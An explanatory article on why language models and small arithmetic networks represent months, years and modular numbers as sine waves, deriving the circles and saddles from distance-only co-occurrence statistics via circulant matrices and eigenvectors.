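# Why neural networks learn Fourier representations when the relation between concepts depends only on their distance

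## What does it mean for a network to represent a concept by sine waves?

A neural network handles a word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a Fourier representation, these numbers follow waves. For example, if we project the vectors for the months, in order from January to December, onto a suitable direction, the values rise and fall like a sine or cosine curve. The name comes from Fourier analysis, the mathematics of splitting a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, have found such waves in large language models and in much smaller networks that only do arithmetic.

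One explanation for the waves is a regularity in the training data. In ordinary text, how often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how many months lie between them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simple class of language models, this kind of regularity is enough to produce the waves. The argument uses a few concepts from linear algebra, which can be introduced using the twelve months.

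### Twelve months as twelve points

A word's embedding is the vector that a model stores for it. Training sets the embedding's values, usually starting from random ones. A large language model also computes new vectors for the word, called activations, at each layer as it processes a particular text. The word "May" is both a month and a verb, and its single embedding has to serve both uses, so in embeddings computed from Wikipedia its vector doesn't fit the pattern of the other eleven months. Activations can use context to reduce this distortion. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, Karkada and colleagues found that it fades from layer to layer once the prompt makes clear that "May" means the month.

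An activation in that model has 2,304 entries, too many dimensions to plot directly. The usual solution is principal component analysis, which subtracts the average of the twelve vectors from each of them, then finds the direction along which the points spread out most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction with the most remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Twelve points never need more than eleven components, and if two or three account for most of the spread, a two- or three-dimensional plot gives a fair picture of the whole arrangement.

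Rotating all twelve month vectors together changes their entries but preserves their arrangement, because their lengths and the angles between them stay the same. It therefore helps to describe the vectors by their Gram matrix, a 12 × 12 table of the inner products between all pairs. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions. Two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix differ at most by a rotation or a reflection, and the table alone is enough to work out where each month falls along the principal components.

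### One cycle a year, then two

We can number the months from t = 0 for January to t = 11 for December. This number is the month's latent coordinate, its position on an underlying scale. It is latent because the model never receives it. The model receives the word "March" as an arbitrary item in a vocabulary, with no sign that March comes after February.

The simplest Fourier representation gives month t two numbers:

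cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12).

Plotting cos(2πt/12) against sin(2πt/12) for each month t places the months 30° apart on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, with December next to January. A second pair, cos(2π·2t/12) and sin(2π·2t/12), moves 60° a month and so goes round the circle twice a year.

| Month | t | Pair with one cycle a year | Pair with two cycles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
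| February | 1 | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.87) |
| April | 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| July | 6 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| October | 9 | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

In the second pair, January and July coincide, as do April and October, so this pair alone does not distinguish the two halves of the year. It adds finer detail to the first pair because neighbouring months are twice as far apart in angle. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) computed month embeddings from a 17-million-word extract of Wikipedia and found a median step of 31° a month in one plane and 66° in another, close to the ideal 30° and 60°.

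The second pair also explains why the months follow the rim of a saddle when plotted in three dimensions. Papers call this shape a "Pringle", after the potato crisp. The circle gives the horizontal coordinates, x = cos(2πt/12) and y = sin(2πt/12), and the first wave of the second pair, cos(4πt/12), gives the height. By the double-angle formula, the height equals x² − y², which is the equation of a saddle.

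Each sine or cosine wave along the latent coordinate is a Fourier mode. Its frequency k is the number of cycles it completes in a year. Its amplitude is the height of its peaks, which for a matched sine and cosine pair is the radius of the circle. Its phase, the point where the cycle starts, doesn't affect the shape, because changing it only rotates the circle. Twelve months allow twelve modes: a constant, a sine and cosine pair for each k from 1 to 5, and a single mode with k = 6 that alternates between plus and minus. A wave with seven cycles a year adds no new mode, because at the twelve months it takes the same values as a wave with five.

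Any twelve numbers, one per month, are a sum of these twelve modes, so any network's month vectors can be written as a sum of waves. Describing them this way is informative because each leading principal component contains nearly a single frequency, and because the amplitudes are very unequal. If a model instead gave the months twelve vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, every non-constant mode would contribute equally to the spread, and no circle would stand out.

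### Distance, rings and open lines

Waves and distances are closely tied, and the Gram matrix shows how. Take two months s and t, and write d for the number of months between them. If the embeddings consist of the two pairs above, with amplitudes a₁ and a₂, the inner product of the two months is

a₁² cos(2πd/12) + a₂² cos(2π·2d/12),

because cos A cos B + sin A sin B = cos(A − B). The calendar positions s and t have dropped out and only the gap is left. With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.5, for example, months one step apart have an inner product of 0.99, months three apart have −0.25, and months six apart have −0.75. January with February gives 0.99, and so does August with September.

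A table with this property has translation symmetry, which means the entry doesn't change when both items shift along the scale by the same amount. The kernel is the function that gives the strength of the relation at each distance. In the example, it is the formula just given.

One line of trigonometry showed that waves produce a table that depends only on distance. Karkada and colleagues go in the other direction, from such a table to waves. Their table records co-occurrence, which is how often two words appear within the same short window of text. They assume that, after adjusting for how common each word is, co-occurrence depends only on distance. January and February would then appear together about as often as November and December. They assume this because nothing in the calendar itself makes one place in the year special. The assumption is still strong, because twelve months make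 66 pairs, which could all have different values, and translation symmetry allows only six values, one for each possible distance.

There are only six distances because the year is a ring. December is one month from January, not eleven, and no two months are more than six apart. The years of history form an open line with two ends. Many of these papers use the physicists' terms for the two cases, "periodic" and "open boundary conditions". The difference affects which waves can occur. A wave on a ring has to return to its starting value after one lap, so it completes a whole number of cycles, while a wave on an open line can end partway through a cycle. The resulting curve is then an open loop with a gap between the first year and the last.

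### Three findings in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that the months and the days of the week lie in order around circles in the activations of two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Years across a span such as 1700 to 2020 lie instead along a smooth curve with two ends, which bends back and forth when one looks beyond the first two principal components. Researchers call these bends ripples, and on the wave account they are the modes of higher frequency. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) read dates, as well as the latitude and longitude of places, from the activations of the Llama-2 models. They used a linear probe, a linear function fitted to recover a quantity from a model's vectors. They caution that a model does not necessarily use a quantity that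 can be decoded from it.

A weighted sum of sine waves can approximate a straight line, and the fit improves with higher frequencies. So if a model represents position along a scale with enough waves, a linear probe can approximately recover that position by finding the right weights. Places have two latent coordinates instead of one, so their waves vary across a map.

### The same waves in arithmetic

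All three findings come from models that learned from ordinary text. The second setting, modular addition, is much more artificial. In modular addition, one adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Months work this way, with p = 12. If January is 0, then November is 10, and five months later is 10 + 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 3, or April. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small single-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) only on this task, with p = 113. The training data contained the right answers for 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 possible pairs, and the network had to generalise to the rest. Each number was entered as a row of 112 zeros and a single one, a format in which 5 is no closer to 6 than to 90.

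For thousands of passes through the data, the network got its training examples right but failed on new ones. Then its accuracy on new examples climbed to nearly 100 per cent, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies in the trained network's embeddings. The later layers relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers. At frequency 14, adding one to a number moves its point 14/113 of the way around the circle, or about 45°.

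Storan and colleagues distinguish modular addition from text by the source of the symmetry. In modular addition the symmetry is exact and part of the task, whereas in text it holds only approximately and comes from the statistics of what people write about months. Predicting text doesn't explicitly require the model to shift anything. The two settings overlap for numbers, which language models both encounter in text and have to add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how different language models represent numbers, notes that their number embeddings also break into Fourier components.

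Nobody programmed these waves into either kind of network. The original transformer design did include hand-written sine waves, but they mark a word's position in the text, which is unrelated to a month's position in the year. The network of Nanda and colleagues learned its position vectors, so it had no hand-written waves at all. Karkada and colleagues get the circle of months from plain word embeddings, which are computed directly from a table of co-occurrence statistics and involve no layers or position vectors.

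The usefulness of waves also doesn't settle why networks learn them. A circle is convenient for calendar arithmetic, and sines and cosines can carry out modular addition exactly. But Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that a network's ability to express a solution in waves does not imply that training has to find it. The small network could have kept memorising its examples, as it did at first. A language model could have put the months anywhere, as long as later layers could tell them apart.

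The frequencies give some reason to doubt that both cases have the same cause. In the text case, the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes, which is why a plot of the first two components shows a clean circle with neighbouring months side by side. By contrast, the arithmetic network's five frequencies are scattered between 14 and 52, and they don't include the slowest possible wave, which completes one cycle over all 113 numbers.

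## How do counts of words appearing together become vectors?

The simplest language models learn only from counts of how often words appear together, so the waves they learn from text must come from those counts. Two steps turn the counts into the months' vectors. The first corrects the counts for how common each word is, and the second compresses the table of corrected counts into a few hundred numbers per word.

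### From counts to M*

Karkada and colleagues count neighbours up to 16 words away on either side, giving an adjacent word a weight of 16, the next one 15, and so on down to 1. They add up these weights for each pair of words over 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia, then divide by the grand total. This gives the co-occurrence probability P_ij, the share of the total weight that belongs to words i and j. Summing P_ij over all words j gives P_i, which measures how common word i is.

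If somebody shuffled the whole corpus at random, P_ij would come out close to the product P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* records how far real text departs from that baseline:

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

The numerator is the actual co-occurrence probability minus the probability expected by chance, and the denominator is the average of the two. Suppose two words co-occur three times as often as chance predicts, so that P_ij = 3 P_i P_j. The numerator is then 2 P_i P_j, the denominator is ½ · 4 P_i P_j, and the entry of M* is 1. The entry depends only on the ratio of P_ij to P_i P_j, so a pair of rare words and a pair of common words with the same ratio get the same entry.

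An older measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), is the logarithm of the same ratio. For a ratio of 3, PMI is log 3 ≈ 1.10, close to the M* value of 1.

| Co-occurrence relative to chance | M* | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| never | −2 | −∞ |
| one third | −1 | −1.10 |
| equal | 0 | 0 |
| 3 times | 1 | 1.10 |
| 10 times | 1.64 | 2.30 |
| 100 times | 1.96 | 4.61 |

PMI can be expanded as the series M* + M*³/12 + M*⁵/80 + …, which has no squared term, so PMI and M* agree closely near zero. They differ at the extremes because M* stays between −2 and 2, while PMI is unbounded. This difference matters a lot when compressing the table.

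### What word2vec trains on

Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, the best-known word embedding algorithm, in 2013. In its standard form, it learns to tell pairs of neighbouring words in a text from random pairs. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is a neighbour. Training raises the inner product of the central word's vector and the neighbour's vector for real pairs, and lowers it for random ones.

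It is easy to work out where this tug-of-war ends for a single pair. Write x for the inner product, P for P_ij and Q for P_i P_j. If the algorithm samples equally many real and random pairs, the average loss from this pair is

P log(1 + e^(−x)) + Q log(1 + e^x).

The slope is zero when e^x = P/Q, so the best inner product is log(P/Q), which is the PMI. Levy and Goldberg published this result in 2014. With k random pairs for every real one, the best inner product is lower by log k. Word2vec never builds a matrix of PMI values, but it implicitly factorises one. It learns two smaller matrices whose product would equal the PMI matrix if every pair could reach its optimum.

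The pairs can't all reach their optimum. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million distinct pairs, but embeddings with 200 entries supply only two million numbers per set of vectors. The vectors can therefore only approximate the optimum, and Levy and Goldberg's result doesn't determine which approximation word2vec finds. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) reports that Arora and colleagues considered the proof insufficient, partly because it leaves out this approximation error.

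The 200-dimensional vectors that fit the PMI table with the smallest squared error do much worse than word2vec on analogy questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", which one answers by adding and subtracting vectors. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) report that word2vec got 68.0 per cent right, while the least-squares fit got 8.4 per cent. Pairs that almost never co-occur have huge negative PMI values, so their errors dominate the fit. Replacing all negative values with zero, a common remedy, raised the score only to 50.6 per cent. *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (2023) also reports that, in a simulation using artificial text with 500 words, a plain factorisation of the truncated PMI table resembled word2vec less closely than two more elaborate methods did.

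### A version with an exact solution

Karkada, Simon and colleagues approximate the loss first and then solve the approximate problem exactly. Near x = 0, the function log(1 + e^(−x)) is close to log 2 − x/2 + x²/8. Substituting this into the loss for one pair, doubling it and dropping the constants leaves

(P + Q) x²/4 − (P − Q) x.

Completing the square turns this into ¼(P + Q)(x − M*)² plus a constant, so M* is the value of x that minimizes the approximate loss. This explains the odd-looking denominator in M*.

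The factor P + Q still gives common pairs more influence than rare ones, and the problem has no known closed-form solution for general weights. The paper's second simplification is to weight all pairs equally. Word2vec already does something similar by skipping many occurrences of very frequent words such as "the". The third simplification is to use one vector per word instead of two. This leaves a least-squares problem of choosing the vectors so that the table of their inner products is as close as possible to M*.

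Judging by the same Wikipedia tests, these simplifications make the embeddings only slightly worse. Embeddings trained with the simplified loss scored 65.1 per cent on the analogies. Factorising M* directly, without training, gave 66.3 per cent and took about ten minutes on a home graphics card. The main directions of variation also closely matched those of word2vec. However, these models are small by current standards, and the tests didn't include other embedding algorithms such as GloVe.

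### Why the largest eigenvectors win

An eigenvector of M* is a pattern, one number for each word, that the matrix only rescales. The eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. Because M* is symmetric, its eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … are at right angles to one another, and the matrix is a sum of simple tables, one per eigenvector:

M*_ij = λ₁v₁(i)v₁(j) + λ₂v₂(i)v₂(j) + …

With only d numbers per word, the vectors can reproduce at most d of these terms. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, a standard result in linear algebra, states that the smallest squared error comes from keeping the d largest and dropping the rest. The vector for word i is then

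w_i = (√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i)).

The entries contain √λ because an inner product multiplies two such entries, and √λ · √λ = λ. Any rotation or reflection of the whole set of vectors works equally well.

For example, suppose there are only two words, and M* is 1 for each word with itself and 0.5 between them. One eigenvector gives both words the value 0.71 and has eigenvalue 1.5. The other gives them 0.71 and −0.71 and has eigenvalue 0.5. With one number per word, the best choice is √1.5 × 0.71 = 0.87 for both, which makes every inner product 0.75. Adding a second number, 0.5 for the first word and −0.5 for the second, raises each word's product with itself by 0.25 and lowers the product between them by 0.25, so the inner products match M* exactly.

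For the months, the relevant part of M* is a 12 × 12 block in a table with 25,000 rows. If the embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce M* in full, their inner products reproduce this block too, and the shape that the months form depends only on the block. Karkada and colleagues derive the waves from this idealised case, but practical embeddings have far fewer dimensions than the full table requires.

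### Negative eigenvalues

All this assumes that the eigenvalues used are positive. If the numbers in the example were swapped, so that each word scored 0.5 with itself and 1 with the other, the eigenvectors would stay the same but the second eigenvalue would be −0.5. To fit the table, the square of each word's second coordinate would then have to be −0.25, which is impossible for a real number, so training with a single vector per word can never represent such a pattern. Something like it could happen with "Los" and "Angeles", which appear side by side more often than either appears near a second copy of itself.

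A model with separate vectors for central words and neighbours, like the original word2vec, can represent negative eigenvalues. In this example, the products have the required signs if the two words have second coordinates of 0.5 and −0.5 as central words, and −0.5 and 0.5 as neighbours. But researchers usually look only at the central-word vectors, which here are (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). These are the same vectors as in the first example, so they don't show the minus sign. In general, the Gram matrix of the central-word vectors is |M*|, which has the same eigenvectors as M* but with every negative eigenvalue made positive.

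Even this result needs an assumption about how training starts. Stretching one set of vectors and shrinking the other to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged, so the loss alone doesn't determine the geometry. Karkada and colleagues remove this ambiguity by starting the second set as a rotated copy of the first.

Negative eigenvalues hardly matter in practice in the single-vector version. The 2025 paper found 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and a 200-dimensional model fills its dimensions long before it reaches the negative ones. Storan and colleagues likewise use only the positive eigenvalues. The two-vector version selects eigenvalues by absolute value, so it also includes large negative ones, and real text has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues estimate the kernel from M*, but their embeddings follow |M*|.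 They give this mismatch as the reason they usually mispredict the overall size of the waves, though their predictions for the frequencies and relative amplitudes are still accurate.

### The order in which training learns the patterns

So far the argument concerns the end point of training. Gradient descent, which changes the vectors in small steps that reduce the loss, also reaches the patterns in a definite order. Suppose the vectors start very small. Let s be the variance of the embeddings along one eigenvector, which should end at that eigenvector's λ. In suitable units of time, the solution of Karkada, Simon and colleagues obeys

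ds/dt = s(λ − s).

Growth is slow at first because s is tiny, then fast, and it levels off as s approaches λ. This takes roughly (1/λ) log(λ/s₀) units of time, where s₀ is the starting value. If s₀ is one millionth, a pattern with λ = 10 is learned by about time 1.6 and one with λ = 5 by about 3.1. The model therefore learns patterns one after another, strongest first, and a model stopped early has the same shape as a finished model with fewer dimensions.

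The vectors start out random, so they don't line up with the eigenvectors, but the paper argues that they turn towards the eigenvectors while still tiny. It drops some small terms in its derivation and conjectures that a full proof is possible. In the Wikipedia experiments, the predicted curves fitted well even with the larger starting weights that word2vec normally uses. The first three patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography, all common subjects on Wikipedia. By the hundredth pattern, the closest words had no obvious theme.

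This order depends on details of the training. Separate tests of the simplifications showed that the clean one-at-a-time steps came from weighting pairs equally, and that word2vec mixes the patterns slightly as it learns. The dependence is clearer in the simplified model of next-word prediction in *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), where a squared-error loss gives the staggered S-curves but a weighted version of the same loss makes all the patterns grow together.

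### A ring in a linear network

Similar mathematics had already produced a circle without any text. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and has to output its properties, such as "can fly". The network multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by a second, with nothing nonlinear in between. It learns the strongest patterns in the data first, each along an S-curve, whereas a single matrix could compute the same function but would learn all the patterns at almost the same time.

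Saxe and colleagues then considered items arranged on a ring, with random properties that neighbouring items tend to share. With many properties, the table of correlations between items is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place, with wrap-around. Its eigenvectors are Fourier modes, from the lowest frequency to the highest. They used their exact solution to calculate how the network's internal vectors for the items develop, and found that these vectors form a circle. The same network develops clusters or a branching hierarchy when the items are grouped in clusters or a family tree, so its design is not biased towards waves.

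Their simulations also show why small starting weights matter. Two networks that started from different small random weights ended up with nearly the same table of similarities between items. Networks that started from large weights learned the same task but ended up with different tables, so a network's performance on its task doesn't determine its geometry.

The ring was built into this data, and the network learned from correct answers. Nobody designs text to contain a ring, so we have to measure whether the month statistics contain one.

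### From word embeddings to transformers

These proofs don't cover transformers. A large language model predicts the next token from everything before it, using many nonlinear layers. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is for word embeddings, and Storan and colleagues say only that the same rule "might" describe the activations of language models.

The main reason to expect some of this to carry over to larger models is the order in which they learn. Karkada and colleagues cite Rende and colleagues (2024), Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) and Favero and colleagues (2025) as evidence that language models learn simple correlations, such as those between pairs of words, before correlations among more words. A transformer might then form a rough map of the months from pairwise statistics early in training and build more complex circuits on top of it. The evidence is somewhat less direct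 than this summary suggests, because Favero and colleagues studied diffusion models, which generate output by removing noise step by step.

Even if networks do learn pairwise statistics first, later training could rearrange their early map of the months to suit whatever the deeper layers compute. The theory of word embeddings doesn't account for this, so the hypothesis has to be tested by measuring trained models.

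## Why does dependence on distance alone produce sine waves?

In the simplified model of word2vec, a word's vector consists of its values in the leading eigenvectors of M*, each multiplied by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. To find the shape the months form, we therefore need the eigenvectors of their 12 × 12 block of M*. Under the symmetry assumption, each entry of this block is C(d), where C is the kernel and d is the number of months between the two words.

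Multiplying a pattern by such a block replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all twelve values, using the same weights around every month. This is like blurring a photograph. A single spike at March becomes a broad hump around March, so the spike isn't an eigenvector. A sine wave is an eigenvector because only its height changes. Karkada and colleagues base their first result, Proposition 1, on this standard fact from linear algebra, which has a short proof.

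### Every distance-only table is a sum of shifts

Let S be the matrix that moves a pattern one place round the ring, so that each month takes the next month's value and December takes January's. Applying it twice, written S², moves the pattern two places, and applying it twelve times changes nothing. The block of months is a weighted sum of these shifts:

M = C(0)·I + C(1)·S + C(2)·S² + … + C(11)·S¹¹.

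Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every pattern unchanged, and C(11) equals C(1) because eleven steps forward are the same as one step back. M is therefore a circulant matrix, like the correlation table for Saxe and colleagues' ring of items.

If every shift merely rescales some pattern, then so does M, and the pattern is an eigenvector. An ordinary cosine wave doesn't qualify straight away, because moving it sideways turns it into a mixture of a cosine and a sine. The complex wave

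v(t) = e^(iωt) = cos ωt + i sin ωt

keeps track of both at once. Its values are points going round a circle in the complex plane, advancing by the angle ω each month. Shifting the wave by one month gives

e^(iω(t+1)) = e^(iω) · e^(iωt),

which is the original wave multiplied by e^(iω), a constant that is the same for every month. A shift of d months multiplies the wave by e^(iωd). On a ring, the wave has to complete a whole number of cycles k, so ω = 2πk/12.

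Adding up the shifts with their weights gives Mv = λ_k v, where

λ_k = C(0) + C(1) cos(2πk/12) + C(2) cos(2π·2k/12) + … + C(11) cos(2π·11k/12).

The sine terms for d and 12 − d cancel, and the remaining sum is the discrete Fourier transform of the kernel. The frequencies k = 0 to 11 give twelve orthogonal waves. A 12 × 12 matrix can have at most twelve orthogonal eigenvectors, so these waves form a complete set.

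The argument does not use the values of C, so every kernel on the ring that depends only on distance has the same eigenvectors. The kernel's values affect only the eigenvalues.

The complex waves with frequencies k and 12 − k share an eigenvalue, so we can add and subtract them to get a real cosine and a real sine. Any mixture of the cosine and sine is also an eigenvector, so the theory predicts that the months lie on a circle but doesn't determine January's angle on it.

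An eigenvector should have length one, but a cosine wave over N points has squared length N/2, so each wave must be multiplied by √(2/N). Frequency k then places the items on a circle of radius √(2λ_k/N). The alternating wave, at k = 6 for the months, has no matching sine wave and contributes a single coordinate of ±√(λ₆/12). Storan and colleagues derive the same circles from group theory, though their formula for the months gives the radius as √λ_k, omitting the factor √(2/N) that all the circles share.

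The kernel has seven values, including the one at distance zero, and seven eigenvalues, for k = 0 to 6. Each set can be calculated from the other, so the radii of all the circles, together with the sizes of the constant and alternating waves, specify the kernel.

### Four seasons worked by hand

The smallest useful example has four seasons. Let each season score 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season:

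| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Take the cosine with one cycle a year, which is 1 in winter, 0 in spring, −1 in summer and 0 in autumn. Multiplying it by the winter row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and by the spring row 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The summer and autumn rows give −0.8 and 0. The result is the original pattern times 0.8. The same calculation for the other three waves gives these eigenvalues, alongside those of a second kernel:

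| Wave | Values from winter to autumn | Kernel 1, 0.5, 0.2 | Kernel 1, 0.1, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Cosine, one cycle | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Sine, one cycle | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Alternating | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

With the first kernel, the seasons lie on a circle of radius √(2 × 0.8/4) = 0.63. The alternating wave raises winter and summer by √(0.2/4) = 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount. The constant wave gives all four seasons the same coordinate, √(2.2/4) = 0.74.

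The inner products of these vectors should equal the kernel's values. A season's inner product with itself is 0.4 from the circle, plus 0.05 from the alternating wave, plus 0.55 from the constant, which adds up to 1. Neighbouring seasons are at right angles on the circle and have opposite heights, so their inner product is 0 − 0.05 + 0.55 = 0.5. For opposite seasons, it is −0.4 + 0.05 + 0.55 = 0.2.

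Principal component analysis first subtracts the average vector, which removes the constant wave and leaves the other three unchanged. Adding the same number to every entry of the table therefore doesn't change the plotted shape.

Now suppose that writers mostly contrasted summer with winter and spring with autumn, so that opposite seasons scored 0.6 and neighbours only 0.1. The table has the same symmetry as before, so its eigenvectors are the same four waves. But the alternating wave now has an eigenvalue of 1.4, against 0.4 for the two waves that form the circle, so it becomes the first principal component. It puts winter and summer on one side and spring and autumn on the other. A plot of the first two components could show spring and autumn as a single point, and the circle would be visible only in the second and third. Symmetry is therefore enough to produce waves, but the first two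 components show a clean circle only if the kernel also makes the slowest wave the strongest.

If a third kernel assigned a score of 0.3 to every pair of different seasons, the three non-constant waves would all have an eigenvalue of 0.7. Any pattern whose values add up to zero would then also be an eigenvector, so a researcher would have no reason to prefer waves as a description.

A word's score with itself can easily depart from the trend of the other distances. As Karkada and colleagues point out, adding a constant to this score adds the same constant to every eigenvalue, so the order of the waves stays the same, but their relative sizes change. If each season in the first table scored 1.3 with itself, the circle's eigenvalue would be 1.1 and the alternating wave's 0.5, and their ratio would drop from 4 to 2.2.

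### Why slow waves usually come first

Blurring weakens fast waves more than slow ones. In a slow wave, nearby months have similar values, so a weighted sum over the neighbourhood keeps most of the wave's height. In a fast wave, the neighbourhood contains both peaks and troughs, which largely cancel.

Karkada and colleagues work this out exactly for an exponential kernel, which falls by the same factor with every extra step. They chose it because it describes their corpus statistics well. On a ring, their kernel also adds the contributions from going round more than once, because when a text mentions April and January, the January may be the one before, the one after or one further away.

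Their Corollary 2 measures position on a scale from −1 to 1, so the whole year has length 2. The parameter σ is the distance over which the kernel falls to 1/e, about 37 per cent. A wave with n cycles a year has the form cos(kx) or sin(kx) with k = πn, and for many evenly spaced items its squared amplitude is

a² = 2σ / (1 + σ²k²).

As printed, the corollary multiplies every coordinate by a further √(2/N), which shrinks the whole figure without altering its shape.

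The denominator grows with k, so faster waves are weaker. For example, with σ = 0.5, or three months, the squared radii of the first three circles are about 0.29, 0.09 and 0.04. The exact formula for twelve months gives slightly larger values of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The first circle accounts for 56 per cent of the spread of the twelve points, and a third component raises this to 65 per cent. A three-dimensional plot of the months would therefore omit about a third of the variation, even under perfect symmetry.

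For an exponential kernel, the first circle's squared radius is always less than four times the second's. The ratio is (1 + 4σ²π²)/(1 + σ²π²), which approaches 4 when σ is large and 1 when σ is small. The fast waves stay this strong because the exponential has a sharp peak at distance zero, which only fast waves can reproduce. They would be much weaker with a smooth bell-shaped kernel.

Even if months co-occur less as they get further apart, the eigenvalues may not decline steadily as frequency rises. Suppose the kernel is 1 for months up to two apart and 0 beyond that. The eigenvalues for one to six cycles are then 3.73, 1, −1, −1, 0.27 and 1. The slowest wave still has by far the largest eigenvalue, but the fastest wave ties for second, and two eigenvalues are negative. So the prediction that each successive component has a higher frequency depends on the kernel's shape, which has to be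 measured.

### What the ends of a line change

Historical years don't wrap around, so the shift argument fails. The entries in their table still depend only on distance, but a year near either end has few or no neighbours on one side. Multiplying a wave by the table therefore scales it by the expected constant in the middle of the range but not near the ends.

For the exponential kernel, the problem still has an exact solution. The kernel falls by a constant factor ρ with each step, so items d steps apart score ρ^d. Mathematicians call the table of these scores the Kac–Murdock–Szegő matrix, after a 1953 paper. *Spectral properties of Kac-Murdock-Szegö matrices with a complex parameter* (Fikioris, 2018) gives its inverse, in which almost every entry is zero. Up to an overall factor, each interior row contains 1 + ρ² for the item itself, −ρ for each of its two immediate neighbours, and zeros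 elsewhere.

A matrix and its inverse have the same eigenvectors, so we can look for them in this simpler table. Multiplying a wave that advances by an angle θ per step by an interior row gives

(1 + ρ²) v(t) − ρ [v(t−1) + v(t+1)] = (1 + ρ² − 2ρ cos θ) v(t),

because the two neighbours of a point on a wave always add up to 2 cos θ times the value at that point. Any frequency and any phase will do here. The restriction comes from the two end rows, which have 1 in place of 1 + ρ² and lack one neighbour. They fit the pattern only if the wave, continued one step past the end, would equal ρ times its value at the end.

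This condition follows from adding a hypothetical year after the last one and taking its weighted sum over all the real years. Each real year is one step further from the hypothetical year than from the last year, so every weight, and therefore the sum, is smaller by the factor ρ. An eigenvector's values are proportional to its weighted sums, so its value must shrink by the same factor from the last year to the hypothetical one.

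A violin string is fixed at both ends, so it vibrates in whole numbers of half cycles. The waves along a line of years are similar, but they only have to be heading towards zero at the ends, as if the string's fixed points lay some way beyond the first and last years. This stretches the waves, so one that would have completed a full cycle along the line completes less than one.

In Proposition 3, Karkada and colleagues solve the same problem for a line with very many points, again from −1 to 1. The line looks the same from either end, so each solution is either a sine or a cosine about the midpoint. The sines have to satisfy

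tan k = −σk.

The cosines are more complicated because of the centring step in principal component analysis. On a ring, the constant pattern is an eigenvector and centring simply removes it. On a line, it isn't one, because years in the middle have more close neighbours than years at the ends. Centring therefore alters the cosines, which become cos(kx) − (sin k)/k, and their frequencies have to satisfy

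tan k = k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²).

The squared amplitudes follow the same formula as on the ring, 2σ/(1 + σ²k²), but with the new values of k. For σ = 0.5, solving the equations numerically gives:

| Component | Ring: cycles | Ring: squared amplitude | Line: cycles | Line: squared amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.09 | 1.62 | 0.13 |
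| 4 | 2 | 0.09 | 2.06 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.04 | 2.58 | 0.06 |

On the line, no two waves share a frequency, so they don't form the matched pairs that make circles. The first wave completes between half a cycle and a full cycle for every value of σ.

These formulas depend on the exponential kernel. Other kernels on an open line generally have no solution this simple, and their eigenvectors are only approximately waves, with the largest errors near the ends.

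### Circles, saddles and ripples

Once every component is a wave, the shape of each plot depends on which waves are plotted against each other. Plotting one sine wave against another gives a Lissajous curve. Two waves with the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, make a circle. A wave with one cycle plotted against a wave with two makes either a figure of eight or an arc that runs through the months in one direction and then back, depending on the phase.

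The months form a saddle when a plot includes only one of the two waves with two cycles a year. Both waves have the same eigenvalue, so the symmetry doesn't determine which mixture of them appears as the third component. Every mixture gives the same shape, because changing the phase only turns the saddle about its vertical axis. In the example with σ = 0.5, the rim rises and falls by 0.32 around a circle of radius 0.55. Its two high points and two low points indicate that frequency 2 is the next strongest. If frequency 3 were next instead, the rim would have three of each.

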